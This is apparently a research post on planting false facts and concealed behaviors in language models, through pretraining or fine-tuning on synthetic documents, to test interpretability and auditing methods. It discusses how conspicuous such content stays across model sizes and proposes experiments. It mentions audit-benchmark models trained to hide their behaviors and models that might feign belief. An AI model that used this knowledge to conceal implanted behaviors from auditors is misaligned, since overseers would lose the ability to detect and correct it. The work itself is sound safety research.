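The most obvious drawback is the computing time required. Each model Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor, and the whole Hubble project used 200,000 hours on older A100s. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, pretraining a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens would take roughly 5.5 million H100 hours. By contrast, planting a behavior in a small finished model can take half an hour on a single A100.

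Each control requires more pretraining. A model pretrained on the false temperature must be compared with one pretrained on the true temperature, and a second pair would show how much the result varies by chance. A flaw in the pretraining data could also mean starting pretraining again, whereas the AuditBench team could correct its flawed fine-tuning data and redo the fine-tuning.

Researchers can reduce the cost by putting several experiments in one pretraining run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments while pretraining a single model with 1.5 billion weights. The experiments changed 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens and barely affected the model's overall performance. Before the main run, the researchers tested combinations of experiments in short continued-pretraining runs and found negligible interactions between them.

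One of the ten experiments planted facts about invented subjects. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they would appear in the next steps. At the end, the model correctly answered 25% of direct questions about them. That is too low for most interpretability tests, but the same procedure could aim for a higher target.

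Shared runs could also solve much of the problem of controls. Suppose researchers have 100 facts, each with a true and a false version. They could pretrain one model on false versions of the first 50 and true versions of the rest, and a second model on the reverse. Each model would be the control for the other's false facts, so two runs would replace 100 pairs of runs.

Two pretrained models still match less closely than a fine-tuned model and its original, because no earlier version of a pretrained model has everything except the planted fact. Even if they start from the same weights and their data differ only slightly, the two models can drift apart over hundreds of thousands of steps. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's may then mostly show this drift. The quality checks of Wang and colleagues are hard to apply for the same reason, since they score a planted model against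 the model it started from. The model from the other run could replace that starting model, but some of the differences would have nothing to do with the planted fact.

Later training can also erase the content or change its effect. Wei and colleagues' model forgot everything it had seen only in the first quarter of training. Tice and colleagues found that documents about misaligned AI made a pretrained model behave worse, but that after identical post-training, this model behaved better than one trained without the documents. They suggest that early exposure may make a behavior easier for post-training to correct. Researchers therefore need to check again after the last stage of training whether the planted content remains and what effect it has.

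### Testing whether earlier content is harder to find

Szablewski and colleagues expect content inserted earlier to be harder to detect. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the pretraining experiments described here can't confirm it, because they measured what models output and not how well interpretability methods work on them. It may also be true of only some methods. Earlier insertion should weaken the constant shift toward the planted topic, which would make the logit lens on activation differences less effective. A truth probe might do better, because researchers fit it to knowledge from pretraining, and a fact learned at the same stage should resemble that knowledge more closely.

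To test the hypothesis, researchers could plant the same facts at three stages in an open model such as OLMo:

| Version | When the model reads the documents | Training that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Throughout pretraining | Midtraining and post-training |
| Middle | During midtraining | Post-training |
| Late | After post-training | None |

Each version would need a control trained on documents with the true facts at the same stage. The middle and late versions could start from one ordinary pretraining run, so the experiment would take three full runs: one with the false facts, one with the true facts and one with neither.

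The researchers would then adjust the number of documents until all three versions output the false facts equally often after their final training stage. The early version would probably need more documents, because more training follows them and can erase the facts. A lower score for that version could then result from the extra documents rather than the timing. The researchers should therefore also compare versions trained on equal numbers of documents and report how often each outputs the facts.

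Uninformed investigators would examine every version with and without a reference model. If early facts were harder to find only when the investigators subtracted the reference model's activations, the likely cause would be the poorer match between separately pretrained models. The researchers could check this by subtracting one ordinary run's activations from those of another that differs only in data order. If early facts were also harder to find from the planted model's activations alone, that would support the hypothesis.

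The Hubble models allow a smaller test without any new pretraining. One of the one-billion-weight models saw the added text throughout pretraining, and another saw it only in the last quarter. Researchers could choose biographies that both models recall equally well and compare how well a probe or the logit lens recovers a person's birthplace from each model's activations. These models have had no post-training, so the comparison would not cover methods that require a conversation with the model.

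## Whether planted content becomes less conspicuous in larger models

Researchers have mostly measured how conspicuous planted content is in models with one or two billion weights, but auditors want to examine much larger ones. If the baking topic were less conspicuous in a 70-billion-weight cake model than in a one-billion-weight one, tests on the small model would overstate how well interpretability methods work on the large one, and if it were more conspicuous, they would understate it.

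Size could affect three quantities differently:

- **Belief:** how firmly the model holds that cakes bake at 450°F.
- **Leakage:** how often it brings up baking in answers about something else.
- **Readability:** how easily a method recovers the topic or the fact from activations on unrelated text.

A large model might defend baking cakes at 450°F in a debate and never mention cakes to someone asking for career advice, yet still have strong traces of baking in its activations. Measuring belief, unprompted mentions, or activation traces therefore reveals little about the other two. In a small Qwen model, for example, adding web text to the training data weakened the activation traces, but the belief persisted.

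### Reasons to expect a fall or a rise

Planted content may be less conspicuous in larger models because a larger model can usually identify a document's topic from fewer words, so a constant bias toward baking improves its predictions less. A larger model also has more capacity to learn a rule that applies only to text about baking.

Fine-tuning may also change a larger model less, relative to its size, but the argument for this is weak. A rank-r adapter has 2r/d as many parameters as a square matrix with d rows. At rank 64, that is about 6.3% for 2,048 rows, a common width in models with one or two billion parameters, and about 1.6% for 8,192 rows, the width of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. However, the rank limits how many directions the change can take, not how far the weights move.

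Planted content might instead become more conspicuous in larger models, mainly because they tend to learn more from each example. Given the same 40,000 documents, a larger model may more strongly learn everything they have in common, including their constant focus on baking. It may also represent baking more distinctly, so that a shift toward baking produces clearer words under the logit lens.

Leakage could also increase or decrease with model size. A larger model may be better at judging when baking is relevant, but it may learn the association with baking more strongly.

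### Belief in larger models

The evidence is better for belief than for the other two quantities. Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. Two facts were egregious, two were subtle and two concerned events before the knowledge cutoff. They tested Qwen 3 with and without written reasoning.

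Scores on open-ended questions were already near the maximum and changed little with model size. Larger models favored the false facts more strongly on multiple-choice questions and when choosing between full descriptions of the true world and the false one, even though they presumably had more knowledge of the true facts to override. The researchers suggest that larger models generalize better from small amounts of fine-tuning data, which fits earlier work on scaling, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

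They also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, using example conversations instead of documents. Belief was strong throughout the series and strongest in GPT-4.1 itself, the most capable. OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes, so this result shows a trend with capability, and size may be only part of the reason.

The recipe could explain some of the upward trend. Slocum and colleagues developed it on the 70-billion-weight Llama, which had the highest scores of the open models. They acknowledge that this may have favored Llama over other families. Scores for Gemma and for Qwen 3 without reasoning were sometimes about 20% lower on the two harder tests. The same problem could affect comparisons between sizes, since a learning rate that suits a 70-billion-weight model may not suit a 1-billion-weight one.

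The size comparison also covers only direct tests of belief, not tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, debates with a second model, or probes of the activations. The researchers cite it to support using an 8-billion-parameter model for the stricter probe, which looks for any direction that separates planted falsehoods from true statements. But a larger model could assert a false fact more firmly and also represent it more distinctly from natural knowledge, so the probe's results at 8 billion parameters don't establish what it would find at 70 billion.

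### Traces in models with 1 to 32 billion weights

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers the widest range of model sizes of any study of readability. It planted the same five false facts in each of four models. The largest is Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, and the other three have fewer than two billion. One of those three is Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, so the same facts appear at two sizes within one family.

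The traces don't vanish at the larger size. In one run, an agent based on the non-reasoning version of GPT-5 saw the activation differences but sent no prompts of its own. It identified the broad objective of 31 of the study's 33 planted models, so it succeeded on at least three of the five false-fact models with 32 billion weights. When it could also send five prompts, it failed on only one of the 33 models, so it succeeded on at least four of the five larger false-fact models.

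The larger models may still have been somewhat harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how much several factors, including the choice of original model, affected the agents' grades. Most of the differences between original models were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Grades were modestly lower only for the nine-billion-weight Gemma 2, whose only planted content was the Taboo game.

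This analysis shows no sign of a size trend, but it is a weak test for one because it estimates a single effect for each original model across agents with and without activation differences. If planted content became harder to read from activations in larger models but easier to find by asking questions, the two changes could cancel out in that estimate.

The study's methods also can't detect one of the changes that size might cause. Before steering with an average activation difference δ̄, or using it in a Patchscope, the researchers rescale it to the typical length η of the model's activations:

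v = η · δ̄ / ‖δ̄‖

They then choose a multiple of v that gives coherent text or a coherent list of tokens. Suppose activations have a typical length of 100 in two models, and fine-tuning shifts one model's activations by 20 and the other's by 2. After rescaling, both shifts have a length of 100, and they look equally strong if they point toward the same concepts. The logit lens also normalizes the vector before decoding it. The results of all three methods therefore depend on the shift's direction and little on its size, although a smaller shift would be harder to see in a model's raw activations.

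Steering strength also complicates the comparison between model sizes. The researchers steered each model as strongly as they could without making its text incoherent. Larger models generally tolerated stronger steering, so the researchers may have steered them harder.

A larger model may also be better at interpreting its own activations. A Patchscope uses the planted model itself as the interpreter, so better results at 32 billion weights could come from better interpretation rather than a clearer trace of the planted content. Activation oracles have the same problem if researchers use a larger oracle for a larger model.

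The evidence on the remedies comes from models of different sizes. Slocum and colleagues measured leakage in the 70-billion-weight Llama. They and Minder's group tested whether adding web text or training on fewer documents weakens the traces in activations, but only in models with fewer than two billion weights. The remedies' effect on a large model's activations is therefore unknown.

### Audits of a 70-billion-weight model

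AuditBench's main results come from the 70-billion-weight Llama, and the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped the auditing agent little with any training recipe. This might seem to show that planted content is harder to read in large models.

But these weak results can't be attributed to model size. Sheshadri and colleagues applied these tools to the planted model's own activations on 50 generic prompts, without subtracting a reference model's activations, and raw activations revealed little in much smaller models too. The models in AuditBench had also been trained to conceal their behaviors.

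Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of their models based on Qwen3 with 14 billion weights. These differ from the Llama models in family as well as size, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of size. The behaviors may also differ in strength, since Kane and colleagues found that only 7 of the 13 Qwen models they checked reliably showed the intended behavior.

### Why results from different studies can't be combined

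Published studies cover many sizes, but they also differ in how much text they use and which weights they train.

| Models | Weights in the model | Synthetic documents per model | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo cake models of Szablewski and colleagues | About 1 billion | Fewer than 1,000 | All |
| False-fact models of Minder and colleagues | About 1 to 32 billion | 40,000 | Mostly adapters |
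| *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* | 27 billion | About 180,000 | Rank-64 adapter |
| Main models of Slocum and colleagues | 70 billion | 40,000 | Rank-64 adapter |
| Document-trained models of Sheshadri and colleagues | 70 billion | 40,000 | Rank-64 adapter |

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses yet another amount of training data, 10,000 documents for each single-fact model. Even the two sets of 70-billion-parameter models differ in their planted content, with false facts in one and behaviors the models learned to conceal in the other.

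If the logit lens revealed the topic less clearly in the 27-billion-weight model than in an OLMo cake model, the difference could come from the adapter, the amount of text or the content rather than the model's size. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for how often their models showed the planted behavior, but all of those models have about one billion weights. Their ranking of training recipes might change in a larger model.

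### Whether models recognize the documents as synthetic

A more capable model might detect that its training documents are artificial. It could then learn less from them, or learn to act as though their claims were true in some settings without adopting them in others.

Slocum and colleagues had models rate how synthetic 40 of the training documents for each fact looked. For most facts, the original 70-billion-weight Llama rated the documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that began with a warning that they were. Training on them still planted the facts, so a model's ability to recognize synthetic text evidently does little to stop it from learning what the text claims.

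Models with a planted fact rated the documents about that fact as more realistic than the original Llama did. For the Kansas vote and the approval of the drug Relyvrio, they even rated the synthetic documents as more realistic than ordinary web text.

There is slight evidence that a stronger model notices more signs that text is synthetic. Revising the documents was partly meant to remove obvious signs of their origin, but it made them look more synthetic to Claude 4 Sonnet and hardly changed the original Llama's ratings. However, Claude models had helped write and revise the documents, so Sonnet may simply have recognized a familiar style.

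Labeling the documents as false weakened only the egregious facts, and more conspicuous labels did no better. These included a statement that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" and a list of the specific claims that were false. Labels in example conversations had the same limited effect, whether they appeared in the user's message or the assistant's reply.

Instructions to pretend kept models from learning the facts from conversations. At the top of documents, the same instructions prevented belief in the egregious facts and weakened belief on the test that compares a true and a false account, but did not entirely block the other facts. Slocum and colleagues therefore think the technique is most likely to fail if a model learns the material as a role to play.

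Such a failure would also distort tests of interpretability methods. If a larger model started pretending without being told to, it might output 450°F in most conversations while its activations represented the claim as fiction. A method that detected no real belief in 450°F would be correct, but researchers would mark it wrong against their answer key.

Models trained on an article about the technique learned the planted facts just as well, so knowing about it didn't trigger this kind of pretense. But none of these experiments compares awareness across model sizes. Labels mattered only for the egregious facts, which suggests that researchers should worry more about which fact they choose than about how realistic the documents look. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* similarly argues that whether a belief changes with context probably depends mostly on its content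 and less on where it came from.

The cake fact is a particularly poor choice for testing newer models, which may have been trained on text about it and recognize it as a well-known planted falsehood. Larger models are more likely to memorize such details, so a comparison across sizes should use unpublished facts.

### A size sweep that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment would plant the same content in models of several sizes from one family. Qwen3 is a practical choice because it comes in versions with 1.7, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Researchers could write 12 new false facts, avoiding egregious ones, and give each a true counterpart as a control. At every size, they would train a separate model on each false fact and each true counterpart.

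They would need two sets of models, because no single recipe can hold everything constant:

| Set | What stays the same across sizes | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical training | Documents, web text, adapter rank and number of training steps | How firmly the models hold the facts |
| Equal belief | Scores on direct questions and on tasks that use the fact | Number of documents and training steps |

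The models with identical training would show what happens when researchers apply a standard recipe to a larger model. The models with equal belief would show whether size matters apart from the strength of the belief. Researchers should choose the learning rate separately at each size, using facts outside the experiment, so that settings developed for one size don't determine the result. They should also repeat part of the experiment with the adapter's rank in proportion to the model's width. A rank of 64 at a width of 2,048 would become 128 at a width of 4,096, which keeps the share 2r/d the same.

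For every model, the researchers would measure all three quantities:

- **Belief:** direct questions, practical tasks that depend on the fact, and a debate with a second model.
- **Leakage:** the share of answers that mention the topic, for prompts on related and unrelated subjects.
- **Readability:** what an uninformed investigator learns from activations on unrelated text, with and without a reference model.

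They should also report the length of the average activation difference relative to the typical activation, ‖δ̄‖ / η, which rescaling hides. The stricter probe needs many facts in one model, so at each size they would run it on a separate model that has all the facts planted in it.

The researchers could apply each method to activations from text that openly discusses a topic, to distinguish a clearer trace of the planted facts from a better ability to interpret activations. If a Patchscope recovers these topics more often at 32 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion, part of any improvement on planted facts probably comes from better interpretation.

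Twelve facts would give a reasonably precise answer. Suppose the change in a readability score between two model sizes has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across facts. The 95% confidence interval for the average change would be about ±13 points, compared with ±25 for the five facts in the existing pair of Qwen3 models.

The experiment would require modest amounts of computing time and money. With 40,000 synthetic documents and an equal amount of web text, each model would train on about 40 million tokens. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so a 32-billion-weight model would take about 5.3 hours on one H100 processor running at 400 trillion operations per second. Training the models at all four sizes would take roughly 900 processor-hours, even if the researchers needed three attempts to match belief in each model of the second set.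 Writing the 24 sets of documents would cost about $1,900 at the $80 per set that Slocum and colleagues paid.

If readability rose with size under identical training but stayed level when the models believed the facts equally strongly, the rise would probably be due to larger models learning the documents more thoroughly than necessary. Researchers could then make large planted models less conspicuous by using fewer documents. If readability fell with size even at equal belief, with and without a reference model, scores from small models would probably overstate how well a method works on large ones. Planting a few of the same facts in the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights would show whether the trend holds in a second model family and at the size AuditBench uses.
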